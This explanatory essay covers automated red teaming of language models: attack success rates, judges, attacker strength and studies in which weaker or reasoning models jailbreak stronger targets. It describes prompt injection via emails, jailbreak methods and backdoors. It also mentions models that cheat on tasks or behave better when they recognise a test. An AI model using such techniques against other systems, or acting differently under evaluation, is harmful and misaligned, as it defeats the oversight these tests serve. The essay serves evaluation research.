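# Using AI attackers to evaluate AI systems, and how strong the attacker must be

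## What it means to test an AI system with an AI attacker

Automated red teaming means testing an AI system by having another AI system attack it. The name comes from security exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy and then reports what it broke. AI developers use the method before they release a model, and outside evaluators use it on models built by others. A successful attack shows the developer a flaw to fix, but a failed attack is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the target is secure or that the attacker is weak. The attacker's strength therefore matters a great deal, as does whether the attacker has to be as capable as its target.

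### The attacker, the target and the judge

Suppose a company sells an email assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads the user's inbox, drafts replies and sends them. The user keeps a private note in her mailbox with the lowest price she would accept for her house, and the assistant must not reveal that note to anyone else.

A test of this assistant has three roles. The attacker (a model, a program or a person) tries to make the system fail, here by sending the user emails meant to make the assistant reveal the price in its reply. The target is the system under test, including any filters around the model. If the model writes a reply containing the price but a filter on outgoing mail catches it, the attack has failed. The judge decides whether each attack succeeded. If the rules allow it, the attacker sees the reply and the judge's verdict, then writes a better email and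 tries again. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the same arrangement in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that no human has to refine the attack.

For the house price, the judge could be a few lines of code that search each reply for the figure. This is close to an oracle, an automatic check that reliably detects whether a failure occurred, but it misses replies that leak the note by hinting at the price without printing the number. Most tests involve vaguer failures, such as "offensive" or "harmful" replies. The judge is then usually another language model, which sometimes misses failures and sometimes flags acceptable replies.

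Tests usually report an attack success rate, or ASR. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on its in-house attacker, defines ASR as the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds within the allowed attempts. Suppose testers prepare 100 mailboxes with different notes and have the attacker send ten emails to each. If at least one email draws out the note in 20 of the mailboxes, the ASR is 20%. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports an ASR, but calculates it as the share of single attacks that succeed. If 25 of the 1,000 emails in the example worked, that rate would be 2.5%.

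The ten emails are the attempt budget, which testers can also set as an amount of computing. If each try has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same *p* in which the chance reaches 98% after 392 tries.

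Attackers also differ in what they can see. A black-box attacker sees only the assistant's outputs, while a white-box attacker also sees its internal workings, such as the model's numerical weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but the main reason to test with it, as NIST explains, is to see how a system holds up against the worst case. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted for the particular defence it faces. For instance, an attacker that knows which filter checks outgoing mail might write its attack to get past that filter.

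### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and unprovoked misbehaviour

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who may, for example, want the assistant to write a fraudulent letter and keep trying until it does.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user or developer plants text in what the model reads to make the model follow their instructions. The user is often the victim. The emails that try to get the house price are prompt injections. NIST attributes the weakness to language models taking in data and instructions through one channel, which leaves the assistant with no reliable way to tell a message it should summarise from an instruction it should follow. CIOL's *How ChatGPT Atlas Is Being Hardened Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes an internal OpenAI demonstration in which a user asked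 an AI agent for an out-of-office reply and the agent, following a malicious email, sent a resignation letter.

An assistant can also misbehave without being provoked by an outsider. It might disclose the price because the user told it to close the sale by Friday. To look for this, a testing model (usually called an auditor) invents a situation, simulates the user, the inbox and the assistant's tools, and watches what the target does. Petri, an open-source toolbox that Anthropic launched in October 2025, works this way, with a separate judge model scoring the transcripts. "Attacker" is a slightly awkward word for an auditor, because its skill lies mostly in building a believable scene. A target that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so the third version of Petri has an add-on that can run the target with the instructions and surrounding software of a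 genuine deployment.

### Why developers automated the work

People used to write most of these tests by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued that this is expensive, so testers end up with too few cases and too little variety. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed one, and it withdrew Tay in 2016 after hostile users got the chatbot to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers.

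Perez and colleagues used a language model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as both attacker and target. A much smaller version, with 1.4 billion parameters, served as judge. The attacker wrote 500,000 questions that might open a conversation, and the judge marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. Further training that rewarded the attacker for drawing out offensive replies pushed the rate above 40%, but it also made the questions much less varied, with 78% containing the same word. Questions from paid human adversaries drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time. The human questions were also far more often offensive themselves, which Perez and colleagues took as a sign that people and models find different failures and that testers should use both.

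A 7-billion-parameter attacker, a fortieth of the target's size, did about as well as the larger attacker, at 4.3%. This is an early hint that an attacker need not match its target, but this target was easy to attack. It was a raw model made into a polite chatbot only by a hand-written prompt, and ordinary questions were enough to make it fail. The result is weak evidence about a model that its developer has trained hard to resist attack.

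By 2026 the practice was routine. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to check whether models tend to sabotage AI research. OpenAI has used a series of in-house attackers in training each production model since GPT-5.2, and ran new rounds of automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra to check its improvements. Cost is no longer the only reason to use AI attackers. In its *GPT‑Red* announcement, OpenAI says that existing red teaming does not scale and that its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, doing so well that the tests have little left to measure.

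### Three uses of a test

The simplest use of an AI attacker is to show that a flaw exists. One email that draws out the house price proves that the assistant can leak it. It doesn't matter whether a brilliant model or a random text generator wrote the email, as long as the judge correctly identified the leak and a real outsider could have sent the email. Perez and colleagues accepted poor test cases because they needed only a few successes among thousands or millions. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize most uses of ASR but do not object to this kind of "existence proof".

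A test can also compare systems, as when Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The attacker then has to be good enough to separate the systems, because one that breaks every assistant, or none, produces no ranking. The number of attempts and the judging must also match, and published comparisons of attack methods show how easily they can differ. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the experiment that introduced a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation, which reported an attack success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older rival. The new method used the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival got only one. In a separate check, they put undisguised requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its randomness set high, and at least one reply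 counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored only slightly higher on that model, at 88%, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the judges differed.

Judges can spoil a comparison even when everything else matches. For a test with one attempt per case, the expected ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Take two assistants that each really leak half the time. On one, the judge catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies; on the other, the figures are 76% and 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the first assistant will show an ASR of 60% and the second 46%, and a buyer would pick the second for no reason at all.

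The most demanding use is to support a claim that a system is safe, because this depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that the attacker finds a flaw of a given kind when the flaw is there. Perez and colleagues wrote that if no test case draws out harmful behaviour, that is evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested. Real adversaries can try other kinds, and need only one success. NIST also warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, describes existing auditors that refuse to play a malicious user, or play one without success, which makes estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic.

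### What makes an attacker strong

"Strong" can refer to at least five properties of an attacker, and they do not have to go together.

General capability means the reasoning, coding and knowledge that broad benchmarks measure. The capability gap is the attacker's score minus the target's, and in controlled experiments attackers tend to do worse as the target becomes more capable relative to them. But a capable model is no use as an attacker if it refuses to attack. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an auditor because it was a frontier model. In their tests of whether targets follow harmful instructions, its safeguards flagged the work as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused it so often that the researchers had to leave its results out of the analysis.

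Training can make an attacker much more effective without making it larger. Tan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to disguise harmful requests, and its attack success rate against one smaller model rose from 22% to 68%. Against another, it rose from 13% to 32%, so the gain depends on the target model. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model and found that it improved even at goals it had not been trained on.

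Access covers black-box and white-box views of the target and, more loosely, any other material the testers give the attacker. Slater and colleagues measured how much such material can change a result. Their auditors tried to get coding agents to cheat on impossible tasks, and a panel of judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditors could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score in one pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1. In another, giving the auditor an unrelated codebase for inspiration cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The models were the same throughout. Surprisingly, the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase, so the auditors may have needed a clearer idea of what to look for more than they needed knowledge of the target. The study used only about 20 runs per condition and found no consistent effect on the two other behaviours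 it tested, so it is too limited to support general claims about which materials help. Still, the materials changed some scores enough that a single score could be misleading.

The number of attempts is the attacker property that a developer can most easily increase. A company can query its own model as often as its computers allow, while outsiders run into rate limits, as Perez and colleagues pointed out. An in-house attacker may therefore get many more attempts than a criminal, even if it is less skilled.

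What the attacker learns from those tries depends on the quality of the judge's feedback. It learns little from being told "failed" ten times, and more from seeing that the assistant drafted a reply containing the price and that a filter then removed it. Wallace and colleagues compared attackers given equal numbers of queries and found that one that could see each result before trying again succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. Feedback can also mislead the attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker trained against an ordinary content-safety judge may end up producing only profanity, even if the judge can recognise other harms.

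A benchmark-based capability gap doesn't account for the attacker's training, how many attempts it gets, or how much feedback it receives. A less capable model with good training, a thousand attempts and an informative judge could well outdo a frontier model that gets one attempt and no feedback.

### Why software security is a useful comparison

Software security has a longer history of using programs to attack programs. Fuzzing tests software by running it on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer can work with almost no skill, so the results of fuzzing show how much an attacker can achieve through the number of attempts alone. Exploit generation goes further and produces a working demonstration that a software flaw can be used to do something forbidden, which helps to show where skill begins to matter. In hacking competitions, cyber reasoning systems (programs that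 find, prove and repair software flaws without human help) compete under common rules. The organisers often plant flaws in the software so that they can count the ones every system missed.

Language models differ from ordinary software in ways that limit the comparison. A detector can report a crash, but whether a reply is harmful often depends on context. Tan and colleagues contrast this with games and mathematics, where the standard of success is clear. Most programs also do the same thing every time they get the same input, while a language model picks its words partly at random, so an email that fails nine times may work on the tenth. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but retraining the email assistant may only make the leak rarer.

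## What a failed attack can and cannot show in theory

Suppose an AI attacker spends a week on the email assistant and never gets the house price. One view is that this means nothing unless the attacker is at least as capable as the assistant. The argument runs like this:

1. Flaws in a capable system are hard to find.
2. Finding them takes capability like the system's own.
3. A weaker attacker therefore misses them.
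4. So a weaker attacker's failure is no evidence that the system is safe.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gives a modern version. It describes red teaming as a "weak-to-strong" problem once targets surpass the people and models attacking them, and it forecasts that any attacker of fixed capability, including human testers, will become less effective as targets improve. The four-step argument goes further than this forecast, because an attacker can become less effective and still provide some evidence.

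### Are flaws in capable systems hard to find?

There is decent reason to think that more capable models are harder to fool. They follow safety guidelines better, as Panfilov and colleagues note, and are better at working out what a user intends. For example, an assistant that understands why a stranger might ask about the lowest acceptable price should be harder to fool than one that doesn't.

Still, a target's capability is not the same as its resistance to attack. Panfilov and colleagues think a target's defence depends mainly on how much safety training it has had, and they use benchmark scores as a stand-in because developers don't publish anything better. A more capable assistant also tends to have more tools and permissions, which give an attacker more places to attack.

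"Hard to find" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to any flaw or to a particular one. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gives an invented example in which a defender tests a large product for ten million hours a year and finds 100,000 bugs, while a lone attacker finds one. The chance that the defender has already found the attacker's bug is only 10%, because different testers find different bugs. In a product like this, finding some flaw is easy, but a given flaw is hard to find even for a tester with enormous resources, so a weaker attacker can find one that a stronger defender missed.

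Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, point out that debugging tends to remove first the faults that tests trigger most often, so the same tests become less likely to reveal the faults that remain. Similarly, if a developer has spent months attacking and retraining its model and last month's attacker now finds nothing, the developer may have fixed only the flaws that this attacker can find.

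### Why an attacker need not match its target

The claim that an attacker must be as skilled as its target to find a flaw is much weaker. The attacker only has to supply one input on which the target fails, which it can do without doing the target's job itself.

Success is also often easy to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but almost anyone can see whether it works.

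When attempts are easy to check, an attacker can make up for a lack of insight by making many guesses. If one email in a thousand gets the system to reveal the price, and the attempts are independent, an attacker that sends 3,000 emails has a 95% chance of at least one success. It doesn't need to predict which email will work or be able to explain why it did.

How far this applies depends on the kind of attack. Panfilov and colleagues studied attackers that imitate human methods, such as role-play and emotional appeals, and an attacker that works by outsmarting its target plausibly needs to be intelligent. Search algorithms with white-box access work differently, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that these searches find effective but unnatural inputs that human testers often miss.

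### When checking is expensive

Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an online essay, traces the opposite intuition to NP, a class of mathematical problems defined, roughly, by having solutions that are easy to check. Outside that class, for example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

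Even in the house price example, the assistant's own report isn't enough evidence of a leak, because it may say it sent the price to a stranger when it didn't. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, requires evidence that the protected information reached someone unauthorised, for example from service records or a log of what the agent did. It also separates failed attacks from runs with too little evidence to judge. If the malicious email never arrived, the run doesn't show that the assistant can resist the attack.

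*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that for some tasks, checking takes almost as much effort as solving. Subtle flaws in long pieces of work are a worrying case. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire codebase. People would struggle to evaluate the codebase reliably, but could much more easily confirm a bug that another model has pointed out. An attacker that can explain the flaw it found therefore helps the judge. But if neither the attacker nor the judge can recognise the flaw, repeated attempts only produce outputs that nobody can classify. Evaluation may then require skill close to the target's, and the judge may need it more than the attacker does.

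Somebody also has to write down what counts as a failure. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging an existing answer against a standard from writing the standard, which requires thinking of the cases from scratch. When language models wrote the standards, they left out acceptable answers, and the resulting tests rejected correct work. Accepting bad outputs is a worse error for a safety claim. Bertolino and Strigini warn that this can happen because an automatic check usually covers only some of the conditions for correct behaviour.

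A test's sensitivity therefore depends on both the attacker and the judge. If the attacker draws out a leak in 80% of leaky assistants and the judge recognises half of those leaks, the sensitivity is 40%. A stronger attacker can't raise it above 50% with the same judge.

### What a clean test does to the odds

Even if a weaker attacker misses more flaws, the final step of the argument holds only if the attacker misses *all* of them. If it can find some, a test that finds none is some evidence that the system has no flaws, and Bayes' rule gives the amount.

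Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the system has a flaw of a given kind, and let *s* be the test's sensitivity to it. A flawed system passes with probability 1 − *s*. If a sound system always passes, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean test is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

If half of 1,000 assistants leak, a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 catches 450 of the 500 leaky ones. Of the 550 assistants that pass, 50 leak, or about 9%. A test with a sensitivity of 0.2 catches only 100, so 400 of the 900 that pass still leak, or about 44%. Passing the weak test slightly lowers the probability that an assistant leaks, from 50% to 44%. Only a sensitivity of zero would leave it unchanged.

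The starting probability matters as much as the attacker:

| Chance of a flaw before the test | After a clean test, *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 98% | 97.5% | 96% | 83% | 33% |

The bottom row is the relevant one if nearly every language model has some jailbreak. Bertolino and Strigini give a similar example, in which 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect and the tests let through 5% of the faulty ones. About 490 faulty programs pass along with the 200 perfect ones, so a program that passes has only a 29% chance of being fault-free. A tester who applied the usual statistical formula would report "95% confidence" that the program was fault-free. Bertolino and Strigini add that the formula gives the same figure whether the program was written by notorious incompetents or by the best company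 in the field.

The calculation assumes that a sound system always passes, but even an acceptable assistant may fail occasionally. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore compares how often an attack succeeds against systems of elevated risk and against systems of acceptable risk. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds 90% of the time against elevated-risk systems and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, a tester who began by assuming a 50% chance of elevated risk can lower that to 10%. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable systems, a failure would lower the chance only to 40%.

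### When testers overrate their sensitivity

So far we have assumed that the sensitivity is known, but it rarely is. The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how careful people can misjudge it. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the beacons attached to the flight recorders and heard nothing. French investigators later asked a group of analysts to map where the wreck probably lay. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) reports that the group gave the search a 0.77 chance of detecting a beacon in the area it covered.

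The analysts had tried to be cautious. They capped the sensors' detection rate at 0.9, because estimates from manufacturers and operators had proved optimistic in earlier searches, and they allowed for the crash having destroyed the beacons. At a sensitivity of 0.77, hearing nothing would cut a 50% chance that the wreck lay in the covered area to 19%. But the wreck was there. Both beacons had apparently failed, so the true sensitivity was close to zero. Because the analysts had doubts about the beacons, they also drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck was in a high-probability part of that map, and the 2011 search found it within a week.

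More attempts don't help an AI attacker that can't detect a whole kind of flaw. If there is a 20% chance that the attacker has this limitation, its sensitivity can't exceed 0.8 however many attempts it makes, and a clean result can't lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to less than about 17%. The plainest case is an attacker that refuses to attack, which testers can at least see, but an attacker that tries hard at the wrong things is more difficult to spot.

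Capability is only one way to raise sensitivity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the red team extra advantages, on the assumption that a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defences, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. This second recommendation complicates the idea of matching the attacker to the target, because a copy of the target matches it perfectly in capability but may well overlook the same things.

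### The rule of three

A tester who doesn't want to guess at a prior can put an upper limit on the failure rate instead. If a system fails at rate *r*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, so if *n* trials produce no failures, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can conclude only that its risk is below about 1%, with the same confidence.

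Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean run limits the failure rate to 0.57%, or one in 174. That is useful for common failures, but a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of a clean run. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, a tester needs about 300 prompts if the true failure rate is one in 100, and about 300,000 if it is one in 100,000.

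These figures assume independent trials. Benchmark prompts often come in families of near-copies, and with 25 prompts to a family, even a modest correlation between their results cuts the effective number of prompts to about 29% of the actual number. With that adjustment, 520 prompts without a successful attack put a rough upper bound of 2% on the rate. Adaptive attacks are even less independent, because each try depends on the last. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes in this way has run one trial, so the attacker's week of work on the email assistant may also count as one. Independent replication, Kaur argues, means starting again with a different operator or random seed.

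More seriously, the rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the kind of input the tester drew. If the assistant handles 3,000 ordinary emails without a leak, it probably leaks on fewer than one ordinary email in 1,000. But if one wording in ten million reliably draws out the price, an adversary who discovers it will send that wording every time and succeed nearly every time. The rule works for what Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls "Murphy's computer", which has to survive random mistakes, but not for "Satan's computer", which has to survive an intelligent enemy.

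Using an AI attacker to generate the test inputs only partly solves this problem. With enough independent campaigns, a tester can bound how often *that* attacker succeeds, but the bound doesn't apply to a different attacker unless there is further reason to think the two are similar. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that testers could use for the comparison.

### What theory leaves open

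Matching the target doesn't guarantee success either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant flaws in it that no tester with bounded computing power can find. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a saboteur who works only through the labels on poisoned training examples can't hide flaws this way. A tester with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the saboteur used can reconstruct the condition that triggers the flaw, though those examples may be hard to get.

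An attacker thus doesn't have to be as capable as the target to find a flaw, and matching the target's capability doesn't guarantee that it will find every flaw. How much a clean test shows depends on *s*, and theory doesn't give its size. Bertolino and Strigini observe that testers can estimate how readily undiscovered faults would show up, but can't measure this with certainty until they have found the faults, when it no longer matters. Fuzzing researchers face a related problem when they estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered.

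Testers can estimate *s* by running the attacker on what Kaur calls a positive control, a model they know to have the dangerous behaviour, and counting how often the behaviour appears. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. The rate can still mislead, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, as Bertolino and Strigini caution for large programs, and because a target that recognises a test may hide behaviour that the control showed freely. Even so, a rough measurement of *s* is better than assuming that it is zero because the attacker is weaker, or close to one because the attacker is strong. The first thing to measure is how quickly an attacker's success rate falls as the target's advantage in capability grows.

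## Experiments that pair attackers and targets of different capability

Panfilov and colleagues measured how attack success changes with the capability gap by pairing 22 attackers with 29 targets, for more than 600 combinations. The models came from different families and varied widely in size. The researchers first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, so that failed attacks would reflect a lack of skill. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human testers. Each attacker tried 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, on each target, with up to 25 attempts per request.

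More capable models were better attackers. Their success had a correlation above 0.84 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. Success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

### A formula for the capability gap

The results fit a fairly simple formula. A model that scores *x* on the benchmark, where a perfect score is 1, gives *x*/(1 − *x*) right answers for every wrong one. That is about 1.6 for a model scoring 0.62 and about 5.7 for a model scoring 0.85. The logarithm of this ratio is called the logit of the score, and Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

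gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

They then predict the attack success rate from

logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*,

where *k* sets how much the gap matters and *b* sets how often an attacker succeeds against a target with the same score. The median values are *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

If the attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero and logit(ASR) is −0.79, so the ASR is about 31%. If an attacker scoring 0.62 faces a target scoring 0.85, the gap is about −1.24. Then logit(ASR) is 1.73 × (−1.24) − 0.79 = −2.94, and the ASR is about 5%. If the scores are swapped, the gap is +1.24 and the ASR is about 80%.

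The table adds a model scoring 0.95 and gives the formula's prediction for each pairing:

| | Target scores 0.62 | Target scores 0.85 | Target scores 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker scores 0.62 | 31% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Attacker scores 0.85 | 80% | 31% | 5% |
| Attacker scores 0.95 | 97% | 79% | 31% |

In this formula, an attacker's success rate falls gradually as its score drops relative to the target's, with no abrupt change where the two scores are equal and no minimum capability below which an attacker becomes useless. An attacker as capable as its target fails on more than two thirds of the requests. To succeed on half of them against a target scoring 0.85, it would need a score of about 0.90. The curve is steepest at that point, so the success rate falls fastest, in percentage points, while the attacker's score is still slightly higher than the target's.

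### What a 5% success rate is worth to a tester

An ASR of 5% can be enough if the tester only wants to know whether the target can be jailbroken at all. With 50 requests, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Even at 0.6%, the chance is about 26%. These figures are probably too high, because the 50 requests share one target, and a target that resists an attacker's style on one request will often resist it on the others. Still, an attacker much less capable than its target has a good chance of proving that the target isn't secure.

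The weaker attacker does much worse if the tester wants a list of requests the target will help with. An attacker as capable as the target would succeed on about 31% of the requests, while the weaker one succeeds on 5%. Even if all the weaker attacker's successes are also on the stronger attacker's list, it has found only about a sixth of that list. A developer who fixed only those failures would leave most of the known problem in place.

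More attempts could make up some of the difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, an ASR of 5% after 25 attempts would mean a chance of about 0.2% per attempt, and the weaker attacker would need about 180 attempts per request to reach 31%. A company testing its own model could run that many at modest cost. But 180 is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. After the easy ones have succeeded, further attempts go mostly to requests on which this attacker may never succeed.

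### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues forecast a decline for human testers, and the formula also shows how quickly it could happen. If a human tester is as good an attacker as a model that scores 0.90 on MMLU-Pro, the predicted ASR is about 50% against a target scoring 0.85, 31% against 0.90, 11% against 0.95 and 2% against 0.98.

This forecast assumes that people can be placed on the same scale as language models, but the two have different strengths, and a skilled human attacker may know little law or physics. It also assumes that the tester stays the same, though in practice testers share discoveries and use AI models to help them. Finally, it assumes that the tester gets no more attempts than before, and that future developers will turn extra capability into extra resistance at the same rate as past developers.

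The formula is also very sensitive to small differences near the top of the scale. Because it uses logits, a rise in score from 0.95 to 0.98 has the same effect as a rise from 0.62 to about 0.81. On a benchmark where scores are already close to the maximum, a few badly worded questions could account for a difference of three percentage points, yet that difference cuts the predicted success rate by more than three quarters. The direction of the forecast is plausible, but I would not plan a testing programme around its numbers.

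### What a benchmark score leaves out

MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning, which are only indirect measures of skill at attacking. Attack success also correlated with scores on the benchmark's social-science questions. This makes sense if the attacks work by persuasion, and Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities directly. The attackers in these experiments were not specially trained to attack. According to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), attackers with such training have succeeded against much larger models with only about 1 billion parameters of their own. The formula therefore applies to models that are given a published attack method but have not been trained to attack.

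The target's benchmark score can also be a poor guide to its robustness. Four early models from Meta's Llama family were far more robust than the formula predicted, which fits Panfilov and colleagues' view that defence depends mainly on safety training. A tester who knew only the models' benchmark scores would have expected many more successful attacks, and might have blamed the attacker for the low success rate.

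### Reasoning models as attackers

A smaller experiment shows how much attackers and targets can differ for reasons other than general capability. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden notes before replying, to attack nine widely used targets. Each attacker received written instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without human help. The test covered 70 harmful requests. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if it scored 5, the mark for detailed help that a layperson could follow.

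The headline ASR of 97% means that 68 of the 70 requests reached the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. This is easy to misread, because even if each conversation had only an independent 10% chance of success, 36 conversations per request would produce a figure of about 98%. The survey repeats the 97% as an "overall success rate" without explaining how it was calculated.

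The separate figures for each attacker are more useful. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on 90% of the requests against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%. Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%, although it is also a large reasoning model. It often told the target its plan, despite instructions not to, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A general benchmark would be unlikely to reveal either problem. Testing with Qwen3 alone would have made all nine targets look much safer.

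The attackers' willingness to continue also affected the results. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded, cited ethical concerns and withdrew. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and stopped asking questions. Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for more detail. An attacker that stops early can show whether a target will give harmful help, but the test will underestimate how much it will give.

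The targets varied even more. Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring help on 3% of the requests, against 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 70B is older than OpenAI's o4-mini and lacks its reasoning abilities, but it was about as resistant, at 33% against 34%. Under Panfilov and colleagues' formula, producing the difference between Claude and Gemini would take a capability gap of about 2.6, similar to the gap between models scoring 0.62 and 0.96 on MMLU-Pro. This comparison is only illustrative because the two studies count successes differently, but Claude and Gemini were contemporaries and much closer than that in general capability.

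Hagendorff and colleagues see an "alignment regression", in which each generation of reasoning models becomes a better tool for breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. Their experiment supports only part of this. When they put the 70 requests directly to the targets, the highest rate of top-scoring replies was about 4%, so the conversations made a difference. But they did not test an attacker without reasoning, so it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed. The attackers also relied largely on strategies listed in their instructions.

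### Attackers that have computing power and no insight

The attackers described so far all used conversation. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used search programs, which add a short string of text to an input and look for a version that makes the target fail. One program chose its strings at random, while the strongest used white-box access to guide its search. None of the programs understood anything about the target's task, so the experiment separates the effect of computing power from that of general capability.

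Most of the targets were classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate email. This made success unambiguous, because an attack succeeded if the target misclassified an example it had previously classified correctly. The experiments used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, by Ganguli and colleagues in 2022, found that larger models were generally harder to attack, but Howe and colleagues point out that the correlation was weak and came from only three sizes. When they tested many more sizes, the effect of size varied by task. On a task of sorting film reviews, the white-box attack beat the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters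 was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

The effect of the attacker's computing power was much more regular. For every attack and model size, attacks succeeded more often as they used more computing, with no sudden jump at the point where they began to work. Larger Pythia models took more rounds of search to break, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each round took more computing against a larger model, because the attacker had to run the target to test attack strings.

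The developer can also use computing power for adversarial training, which means attacking the model and training it on the successful attacks. On several tasks, five rounds cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. But Howe and colleagues calculated that, for every model size, when the developer doubled the computing power used for training, the attacker needed more computing power to keep its ASR at 2%, but less than twice as much.

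Larger models shifted this balance towards the developer. They needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more compute. If the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as an extrapolation from tests of one type of defence, mostly on classifiers. Commercial systems usually add filters and other safeguards, which could change the rates for both attackers and developers.

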